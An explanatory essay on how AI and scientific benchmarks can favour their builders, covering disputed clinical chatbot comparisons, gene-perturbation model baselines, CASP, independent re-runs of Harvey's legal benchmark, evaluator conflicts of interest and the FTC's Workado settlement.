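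But the reversal also appeared when NYU's physicians scored answers to clinicians' queries without HealthBench's rubrics. Scoring answers and choosing between them can produce opposite winners from the same judgments. For example, if system A scores 4 against B's 3 on 60 questions, and 2 against B's 4 on the other 40, A wins the paired comparison by 20 percentage points, but B's average score is 0.2 points higher. This probably doesn't explain the reversal here, because OpenEvidence also won when Feng and colleagues counted only the large differences.

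The two studies also scored different dimensions, and each list favours the study's winner, although each can be defended for its intended use. NYU's physicians scored clarity, which suits a fluent chatbot, but not the quality of the citations. Feng's physicians scored source quality and verifiability, which suit a tool built around citations, but had no separate dimension for clarity. Both studies also scored correctness and completeness, however, and the general-purpose models did better on these overall in one study and worse in the other, so the different dimensions can't fully explain the disagreement.

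Matching physicians to their own specialty should make their judgments of accuracy more reliable. It may be less suitable for judging usefulness, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary on iamedicale.org of a JAMA study, reports that between 35% and 88% of the questions doctors ask OpenEvidence, depending on the specialty, are outside their own field. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. A cardiologist can spot a mistake in an answer about heart failure but can't easily tell whether the answer would be clear to a dermatologist.

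### Browsers, APIs and versions

Vishwanath and colleagues typed every question into the clinical tools' websites by hand but ran the general-purpose models through APIs. One reviewer objected that a website can have hidden instructions, shorter default answers and limits that cut text off. The authors replied that the clinical tools had no public API and that clinicians use the websites anyway. They rejected the reviewer's suggestion to match the length or format of the answers, because these affect how easy a product is to use.

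This is a good argument for testing OpenEvidence in a browser, but it also supports testing ChatGPT the same way. The authors answer that hospitals often use general-purpose models through APIs. Hospitals can choose the settings when they use an API, so the comparison is fair for a hospital buying a system but less clearly fair for a doctor using a phone.

Feng and colleagues used APIs for every system, and OpenEvidence gave them access to its own. They gave the general-purpose models web search but only limited clinical prompting. This may have put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, as it wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference for accuracy was −23.2% when its answer was shorter and 2.1% when it was longer. This doesn't prove that length caused the losses, because longer answers may go with easier questions. But Feng and colleagues could easily have tested this by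 adding a sentence to the prompt asking GPT-5.5 for more detail.

On the two public benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench, the comparison also mixes versions from different dates. When Vishwanath and colleagues revised their paper, they switched to newer general-purpose models and queried them in February 2026, but kept the clinical tools' answers from September to November 2025. The clinical tools could have improved by February, so this comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested all the systems on the clinicians' queries in February, so this problem doesn't affect their main evidence.

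OpenEvidence could also have improved between February and June, when Feng and colleagues tested it, but the company doesn't publish version numbers. The GPT and Claude models also changed between the two studies.

The available evidence doesn't show how much each of these causes contributes to the disagreement. The source of the questions and the way the judges assessed the answers probably each explain some of it. A decisive experiment would run both sets of questions on the same versions of every system, then have both groups of physicians score the answers and choose between them. Feng and colleagues' questions are public but NYU's aren't, so outsiders could do only half of this experiment without NYU's help.

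### Accusations and replies

OpenEvidence responded on social media to the NYU study and asked Nature Medicine to retract the paper and apologise. Kucharski lists three of its objections. The company said that general-purpose models had already been exposed to the answers to common benchmark questions, that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style, and that the researchers added the clinicians' queries only after reviewers had criticised the other two tests.

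The first two objections repeat what the reviewers had said, and the authors acknowledge both problems in the published paper. The third is true but minor, because peer review is supposed to lead to better tests, and the journal's editor had specifically asked for one with physicians who didn't know which system they were judging. Still, the authors chose the new queries after reporting that the general-purpose models won, and they published the scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. OpenEvidence also complained that they hadn't explained how they selected the queries.

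UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, raised similar points. Its chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, told Palmer that LLM judges "tend to reward family resemblance". UpToDate also criticised the small sample, which others can't reproduce, and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer.

OpenEvidence's most serious charge is that the authors had an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company said the authors had asked for access to its API for an in-house medical AI that would compete with OpenEvidence, and that when it refused, "this paper coincidentally appeared". Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests under the journal's and the institution's rules. He declined to comment further.

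The authors began querying OpenEvidence in September and submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, so a refusal could have prompted the study only if it came before the querying began. The public record doesn't settle whether the authors should have disclosed more. A hospital that is developing its own medical AI has a stake in how people see commercial ones, but it is unclear whether this result favours NYU's project. If NYU's system is based on a general-purpose model, the result makes it look good. If it is another specialised model, the result suggests that it may not be worth building.

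OpenEvidence has a more obvious interest in the second study, since its product was one of those tested. Feng and colleagues disclose the company's role in detail. But OpenEvidence decided when to propose a study and whom to ask, and it had reason to think that its users' questions would suit its product. It probably wouldn't have proposed the study if it had expected to lose.

The company's attitude to benchmarks also seems to depend on the result. In 2025 it announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026, three months after it criticised the use of MedQA, its new model Darwin got the first perfect score on that benchmark, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. The company's criticism may still be right, but if exposure to the questions makes GPT-5.2's MedQA scores hard to interpret, it is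 also a reason to be cautious about Darwin's 100%.

Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the company will grant researchers API access case by case, and only if it can advise them on how to run the test properly. This arrangement could prevent mistakes, such as answers cut off by a browser, but the company can also refuse access for studies in which it expects to do badly.

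Companies can be just as selective with results they didn't commission. In July, a group led from Stanford and Harvard published NOHARM, a safety test in which four clinical tools made fewer severe errors than general-purpose models. In a separate part of the study, some physicians could use any tool they liked, and OpenEvidence (2026) announced in a press release that they had chosen it more often than all other chatbots combined. Its competitor Doximity announced that it had outranked OpenEvidence on safety, although Palmer reports that the differences between the clinical tools weren't statistically significant. Neither announcement shows that one clinical tool gives better answers than another.

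### When the competitor is simple addition

Biology has a similar dispute about specialised models, but it concerns the choice of competitor and the measure of success rather than the source of the questions. Researchers who want to know what a gene does often switch it off or turn it up and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Testing every pair of genes this way would take far too many experiments, so several teams have trained large models on data from millions of cells to predict the results.

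*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven such models with deliberately simple methods. One dataset contained experiments on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half. They repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

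The simplest useful competitor added the effects of the two genes on a logarithmic scale. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B also doubles it, this method predicts that turning up both will quadruple it. It uses no data on pairs. All seven models had larger errors than this method. In predicting the effect of a single gene they hadn't been trained on, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average of the training data.

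Addition is not a commercial product, so commercial interest is an unlikely explanation for its win. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did choose the measure of error, and Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) focus on that choice in a later reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They argue that common measures can barely tell a good prediction from an uninformative one. Most genes hardly respond to any given change, so a method that always predicts the average has a small error even if it misses everything of interest. On measures that they checked for this problem, deep-learning models did beat uninformative methods such as the average.

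The objection is reasonable, but beating the average is easier than beating addition. The reply comes from people who work on such models, and they too chose the measures. Readers can still judge their argument, because both sides use public data and anyone can calculate both kinds of error.

The clinical studies would benefit from a similarly simple competitor. The NYU study included Google's AI summaries, and neither clinical tool did significantly better than these on the queries that all the systems answered. Feng and colleagues did not include an equivalent. Testing a general-purpose model with a short prompt asking for cited guidelines and an answer written for specialists would have shown how much of OpenEvidence's lead comes from work that a hospital couldn't easily copy.

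### What each study allows people to claim

The NYU paper's title says that general-purpose models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. One reviewer objected to drawing conclusions about whole product categories from two clinical tools and three general-purpose models. The authors removed their grouped statistics, but the title still compares the categories. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that 12 physicians gave higher average scores to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 than to OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on queries that NYU clinicians had sent to a general-purpose system, using the versions available in February 2026. The study doesn't show that these models are better for looking up and checking medical evidence, because it didn't assess citations.

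Feng and colleagues' study supports the claim that physicians who responded to OpenEvidence's survey preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on clinical questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. OpenEvidence also led on HealthBench questions, so its lead wasn't limited to questions from its own users. The lead could still be smaller against general-purpose models with better prompts, or among physicians who didn't respond to the survey email.

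A hospital choosing between the two kinds of tool needs to know what its own doctors will ask before it can use either result. If they mostly want quick answers with sources, Feng and colleagues' questions are probably closer to their needs, while NYU's may be closer if they also want help with writing. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

The gene study supports a claim only about the seven models it tested, on its datasets and measures of error, and the word "yet" in its title limits that claim to the time of the study. A company with a newer model could challenge the result by running that model on the same pairs of genes and publishing its error next to the error from addition.

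## Independent benchmarks and independent re-runs

People who sell none of the products may still need a developer's test questions, money or permission to publish, and they may know one product much better than another. A buyer who trusts only their tests may therefore still face disputes like the one over clinical tools.

### What makes a comparison neutral

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster set three conditions in the 2013 version of their plea for neutral comparisons. The comparison must be the paper's main purpose, which rules out papers that introduce a new method. The authors must be reasonably neutral, and someone who has used several of the methods as a consultant is a better candidate than someone who published one of them six months ago. The authors must also choose the methods, data and measures of success rationally, ideally by sampling datasets from the whole field they want to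 draw conclusions about.

Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, add that a comparison's authors should have about equal experience with every method, at least as a group. A person with no stake in the result can fail this condition. Suppose an academic who has used G every day for two years opens S for the first time to test it. The academic gains nothing if G wins, but knows how to get good answers from G and not from S. Specialists in each method can solve this by working together, as experts on two competing curve-fitting techniques have done.

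Boulesteix and colleagues also suggest ranking evidence about methods in the way that medicine ranks evidence about treatments.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | Reviews that combine several neutral comparisons |
| 2 | A single neutral comparison |
| 3 | Reviews that combine several non-neutral comparisons, leaving out the methods their authors preferred |
| 4 | Results for the other methods in a single non-neutral comparison |
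| 5 | Results for the preferred method in a non-neutral comparison, and expert opinion |

On this scale, a company's score for its own model ranks no higher than an expert's opinion. The scale mostly reflects who did the study, so it can mislead when a neutral study is small. Boulesteix and colleagues calculate that researchers need about 43 datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in error rates, if the difference typically varies by seven points between datasets. Most of the comparisons of gene-activity classifiers they discuss used two to 11 datasets.

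For an AI benchmark, it helps to ask separately who wrote the items, who paid, who ran the models and who decided what to publish. Whoever writes the items controls the mix of questions and the reference answers. Whoever runs the models controls the versions and settings, and whoever decides on publication can hide a loss. The funder may have no formal say but still decides which tests exist. With FrontierMath, Epoch AI organised the writing, runs the models and may publish any score, but OpenAI paid. The arrangement was almost the reverse in Feng and colleagues' study, where OpenEvidence supplied the questions and outside researchers did the analysis and published it.

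### A blind challenge from start to finish

Biologists have used a very strict independent test since 1994. Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests software that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

A round begins when laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose shapes they have measured, or will soon measure, but haven't published. The organisers post the sequences over several months. Each team runs its own software and submits predictions by a deadline, normally three days for automatic systems and about three weeks for teams that adjust their predictions by hand. A team may submit up to five predictions per protein but must say which it considers best. Assessors who aren't competing then compare the predictions with the measured shapes, seeing only team numbers instead of names. The teams meet in December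 to discuss the results, which the organisers publish. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the main measure.

DeepMind had a strong interest in winning, but the format gave it few ways to bias the result. It couldn't train on the answers, which were unpublished, or pick the version that happened to score best, because teams get no scores before the deadline. Its rivals ran their own software, so DeepMind couldn't configure it badly. The result still depends on some choices, since the test uses only proteins that laboratories can measure and happen to be studying, and the organisers choose the main measure.

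When each team runs only its own system, the result depends on the team's skill as well as the system's quality. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest having the experts run their rivals' methods too. For example, the makers of S and G could each run both models on the same new tax questions.

| | S's score | G's score |
|---|---|---|
| Run by the makers of S | 80% | 70% |
| Run by the makers of G | 74% | 78% |

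Four comparisons of models S and G can all be correct yet give different results, because they measure different things. A test run by the makers of S would put S ahead by ten points, and one run by the makers of G would put S behind by four. In a blind challenge, where each company enters its own model, S would win by 80% to 78%. A firm that has never used either model should probably look at the scores obtained by testers who are also new to both, 74% for S and 70% for G.

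Blind challenges are harder to organise for language models. Few questions about tax or medicine have an answer that a laboratory is about to reveal, and a company that received the questions could ask its staff to answer them. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes a supervised alternative called PeerBench, in which models answer inside a sealed system. The organisers would regularly replace questions with others from a larger bank and publish the old ones after a delay. PeerBench is meant to add a layer of certified results while keeping open benchmarks.

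### Standing evaluators

More commonly, one organisation tests every new model. Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company, combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index and describes them in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the index. Five of the nine tests, which carry 60% of the weight, are private.

Artificial Analysis has no model of its own in the ranking, so it has little reason to choose weights that suit one model or to hide a model's bad result. But some of the tests come from companies with their own interests. FrontierCode, 15% of the index, comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Neutrality also doesn't make the index's four equal shares right for every user. A software firm, for example, should give coding much more than a quarter of the weight.

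Even neutral evaluators can treat models unequally when something goes wrong. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest borrowing blinding from clinical trials. The person who decides whether to look for faults would see the models only as A, B and C, without error messages that reveal which is which. In the earlier example of the two software faults, engineers who saw two unnamed models with the same score would have had no reason to check only one.

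Medical researchers also normally count every enrolled patient, including those who dropped out. For benchmarks, Boulesteix and colleagues suggest that when a method produces no result, it should get the score of a simple reference method or of the worst competitor. The NYU study of clinical tools instead left refused queries out of its significance tests. Counting each refusal as the worst answer would have lowered UpToDate's position further, though a refusal can be better than a dangerous answer.

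### Two re-runs of one legal benchmark

Evaluators can also run a developer's test themselves. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reports that LAB has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law and over 75,000 grading criteria written by experts. In one task, a model must read the contracts of a company that is for sale and report which ones restrict a change of ownership. The model passes only if its work meets every criterion. Harvey says its own teams use LAB to evaluate its products.

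Two outside evaluation companies have run models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. In the version described in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis used its own harness and simpler prompts, removed Harvey's special tools for making documents, required exact file names and used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the only judge. Its later version, described in *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, has three judges and no longer gives credit to work that contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. Vals AI kept Harvey's harness, tools and scoring in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) but made some repairs.

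Nine models appear both on Vals AI's list and among the top 15 entries on Artificial Analysis's.

| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
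| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 6.3% | 6.9% | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The last column comes from Artificial Analysis. Muse Wonder Full beats GPT-6.2 Astra by seven points in one re-run and loses by two in the other. With only 120 tasks, each score has a standard error of three or four points, so neither gap is conclusive by itself. The pattern across models is clearer. The four OpenAI models rarely hallucinate and get similar scores from both evaluators. The Meta, Alibaba and SpaceXAI models hallucinate more and score 9 to 14 points lower with Artificial Analysis than with the other evaluator.

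The new rule is the most likely cause, because the evaluators otherwise agree. Muse Wonder Full meets 96.1% of the individual criteria according to Vals AI and 95.5% according to Artificial Analysis, while GPT-6.2 Astra meets 94.6% and 93.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because it hallucinated mostly on tasks it would have failed anyway, or because the Artificial Analysis harness suits it better.

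A law firm would probably prefer the ranking that penalises hallucinations. Artificial Analysis added the penalty in collaboration with Harvey, whose studies had found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer. Harvey's knowledge therefore seems to have improved the outside test, but Harvey also gained influence over how outsiders score its benchmark.

Neither re-run measures the advantage Harvey's products have on Harvey's own benchmark. None of the 44 models on Vals AI's list is a Harvey product. If Harvey entered one, the outside harness would prevent Harvey from handicapping its rivals, but Harvey would still have written the tasks and the criteria. An earlier Vals AI study is a better test of the product. It compared five legal AI tools with a group of lawyers on seven tasks, and Harvey came first, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against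 Human Lawyers*. All five tools were specialised, so the study can't show whether Harvey beats a general-purpose model.

Artificial Analysis's list includes one comparison of that kind. OpenAI's specialised model, Astra for Law 6.2, leads with 20.8%, nearly six points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The specialised model has a built-in legal search index, which may account for the difference, but with 120 tasks the gap could also be chance.

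Re-runs also help find mistakes. Vals AI noticed that the judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word documents, although some criteria depended on them, and it contributed a fix to Harvey's code. Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no model could meet from the private tasks. A model has to meet every criterion to pass a task, so one impossible criterion makes the task impossible. If the 17 were all in different tasks, 14% of the test was impossible to pass.

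### GDPval and HealthBench under outside control

Artificial Analysis also re-runs two of OpenAI's tests. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives every model the same tools for OpenAI's work tasks and compares their results in pairs, with the models' names hidden. The top three models, Claude Opus 5.5, Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are within ten rating points of each other, with margins of error of about 25. No OpenAI model is among the top 15 entries. OpenAI's models may still have some advantage on tasks OpenAI selected, but not enough to put them near the top. The re-run uses LLM judges, while OpenAI used experienced professionals, so the two rankings may also reflect different criteria.

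The HealthBench re-run changes less. According to Artificial Analysis, it still uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. The questions, rubrics and judge therefore all come from OpenAI, and only the model runs are independent. This would not satisfy the reviewer of the NYU study who objected to the same combination.

The three forms of independent testing remove different sources of home advantage.

| Source of home advantage | Blind challenge | Evaluator's own test | Re-run of a developer's test |
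|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Removes it | Removes it | Leaves it |
| Reference answers and rubrics | Removes it | Removes it | Leaves it, apart from corrected mistakes |
| Judge that favours its own answers | Removes it if no model judges | Removes it if no contestant judges | Removes it only with a new judge |
| Badly configured rivals | Removes it | Mostly removes it | Mostly removes it |
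| Repeated tuning on the test | Removes it | Reduces it if the items are private | Leaves it if the developer has the items |
| Unpublished losses | Removes it | Mostly removes it | Leaves the choice of which tests to release |

The first column applies only when the organisers have no stake and publish every entry's results, as in CASP. The second column doesn't apply when an evaluator uses items from a company with a model in the comparison.

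### What developers can offer

If evaluators refused all developer-built tests, they would lose many of the tests they use. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs versions of tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, IBM, ServiceNow and Cognition, among others.

One reason is money. If each of Harvey's 75,000 criteria took a lawyer ten minutes to write and check, they would take 12,500 hours in total, or more than six years for one full-time lawyer. That is a modest expense for a company valued at $11 billion, but a university group would struggle to pay for it.

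Developers can also reach more experts. *Introducing HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 physicians from 60 countries, while the NYU researchers had 12, all from the US. A larger and more international group is more likely to notice when a rubric depends on local practice, such as which drug doctors usually try first.

The third advantage is knowing what people use the product for. OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* covers three kinds of work clinicians bring to ChatGPT: consultation about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Feng and colleagues' sample from OpenEvidence left out documentation. A hospital whose staff do all of these things would learn more from both companies' questions together than from either set alone or from questions an outsider made up.

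A developer can offer all three without controlling the comparison. It could pay for the experts and give its logs, with personal details removed, to an outside group. That group would draw the sample, approve the rubrics, run the models and publish the result, whether or not it favors the developer. The contract has to guarantee this in advance, along with the group's right to name the sponsor, which Epoch AI at first lacked with FrontierMath.

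Some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal commits to publishing the result if the researchers follow the plan. A developer that agreed to such terms could no longer withhold the results of a test its model lost.

### Ignoring the builder's own entry

A reader who has only a promoter's test can ignore the promoter's model and compare the others, because the promoter usually has no reason to prefer one rival to another. Boulesteix and colleagues' scale reflects this by placing results for the other methods one level above those for the preferred method.

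Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster warn that a promoter may run its rivals carelessly, and their survey supports this. Papers that introduced a new method compared about as many methods as papers that only made comparisons, even though their authors had also spent much of their time developing the new method. Each rival therefore probably got less attention.

Combining tests from several promoters helps if their mistakes differ. Suppose nine companies each compare their own model with G and H. Carelessness lowers G's and H's scores by amounts that vary from test to test, with a standard deviation of three points for each model. In one test, the error in the gap between G and H has a standard deviation of 4.2 points (3 × √2). Averaging the nine tests reduces this to 1.4 points. But if G needs an unusual setting that none of the nine companies knows about, G's average will be too low however many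 tests the reader combines.

The choice of questions can also affect how the rivals compare with each other. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5's win difference for accuracy was about 20 points worse than Claude's on the questions from OpenEvidence's users, but about one point better on the HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence had no obvious reason to favour Claude, so its questions may have suited Claude's way of answering, or GPT-5.5's short answers may have hurt it more there. A promoter that keeps questions because G failed them creates a larger problem, because G will still trail H on those questions after a reader crosses out the promoter's model.

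The rule is most useful when a model does well on a competitor's test. When GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, carelessness by Google could only have lowered Astra's score.

### Evaluators with customers

An evaluator that has no model of its own can still have a stake in the ranking. Maini and Bansal's *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a post for the ICLR machine-learning conference's blog track, discusses companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. Its main example is Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere among its customers while running a private leaderboard. Such a company could please a customer by testing what the customer's model does well.

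Maini and Bansal argue that the ranking could favour customers even if everyone acted in good faith, because the same experts might write the training examples and judge the answers. They simulated this with two imaginary companies, using GPT-4o as the experts at Alpha and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the experts at Beta. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained model A on Alpha's answers and model B on Beta's. Both companies then judged the two models' responses to about 800 new queries.

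| Judge | Prefers model A | Prefers model B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Beta | 39.1% | 60.9% |

On a rating scale like Chatbot Arena's, A leads by seven points when Alpha judges and trails by 81 when Beta does, even though neither company had let its customer see the test.

Maini and Bansal calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two may judge differently. But both figures come from the same 93-query gap, between the 407 queries that Alpha awarded to A and the 314 that Beta did. The percentages differ only because Maini and Bansal divide that gap by different totals. The two judges disagree in the expected direction, but the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement comes from each judge's bias. A real company's bias might also be smaller than a single language model's, because a company employs many people with different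 tastes.

They propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their business with the companies they rank. They also point to the finance industry, where rules require firms to separate departments whose interests conflict. A data company could similarly separate the people who write training examples from the people who judge the models.

Other evaluators have looser ties to developers. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis said it had supported Meta by evaluating Muse Spark 1.1 before release. It has also partnered with Google DeepMind on a benchmark. There is no sign that it favoured Meta, whose model it placed nine points behind the leader on its index. But a developer that gets scores before release can use them to choose between versions, as some did at Chatbot Arena. A disclosure statement should therefore cover payments, early access and the number of versions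 tested.

### Independent tests of the wrong thing

An independent test may still not match a buyer's needs. Artificial Analysis's *Healthcare & Medical Index* ranks models for clinical and healthcare-support work. The company used a US database of occupations to weight each ability by how often healthcare tasks require it. This procedure is reasonable and doesn't depend on any model's score.

Yet only half of the index is specifically medical: 25% for knowledge of health, 10% for not making up answers about it, and 15% for reading long medical records. The other half comes from general tests of office work, business software and academic reasoning. The index doesn't include HealthBench. This mix may suit a hospital that wants help with administration. A doctor choosing a tool for drug doses would learn more from Feng and colleagues' study, despite OpenEvidence's part in it, because its questions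 are much closer to what the doctor will ask.

The first version of Artificial Analysis's legal re-run had a similar weakness. A document that met every criterion could get full marks even if it also contained a serious fabrication that few lawyers would accept.

### What a fair comparison should report

Boulesteix and colleagues name three minimum requirements for comparing statistical methods. Researchers should state their rules for including datasets, explain how they handled missing results, and consider how well they know each method. They describe these requirements as easy to satisfy.

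The first is meant to stop researchers from dropping data after seeing the results, which even honest ones may do when a new method does badly on one dataset. Boulesteix and colleagues recommend a flowchart, like those in reports of medical trials, that shows how many datasets the researchers considered, how many they removed and why. They accept rules that favour the new method if the researchers say so plainly and limit their conclusions to similar data.

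The company that makes S could provide the equivalent for an AI benchmark in one paragraph. It would say that its staff wrote 450 questions in May, 80% of them lookups to match the share in customers' requests in April, and removed 50 ambiguous ones before running any model. Two outside tax advisers, one of them a customer, wrote the reference answers. The company had tried 12 versions of S on other questions before it ran S and the latest version of G once each in September, with web search and each developer's recommended settings. G refused three questions and S refused none, and refusals counted as wrong. A tax adviser marked the answers without seeing which model had written them. The company would publish separate scores for lookups and complex cases and list any other tests on which it had compared the two models.

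This paragraph lets a reader whose cases are mostly complex see that the headline result doesn't apply to them, and it gives G's developer enough detail to object, but it doesn't make the comparison neutral. Artificial Analysis's short list of how its version differs from Harvey's original is a good example of the same kind of disclosure.

### The Workado case

US law sets some limits on how a company can advertise a test result. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Workado. The company had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate.

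The FTC sets out its allegations in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. Students in Norway had developed Workado's underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on new academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results. Workado did no tests of its own and advertised the accuracy figure for academic text, although it promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and similar writing. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

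The FTC's announcement described 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text and said the tool did no better than a coin toss. This is misleading too, because in the complaint 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, which leaves out how it did on human writing. If the 74.5% comes from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have been right about roughly 96% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), while a coin toss would have been right about half. The tool was still far worse than advertised, but the FTC also picked the figure that best supported its case.

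The announcement attributes the 53% to "independent testing". The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model. The FTC could use their results because the students had published the bad ones along with the good.

The FTC approved the final order 3-0 in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says this evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must also keep the evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

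The order binds only Workado, and the case didn't involve a comparison with a rival, but its reasoning could still matter for promoter-built tests. The 98.3% was a real result for research abstracts, and the FTC objected to Workado's using it for other kinds of text. A company that wins on its own customers' questions and then advertises its model as better for everyone is also applying a narrow result too broadly. It is unclear how much evidence such a claim would need. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing, but will probably require information about how the developer trained and tested the model.
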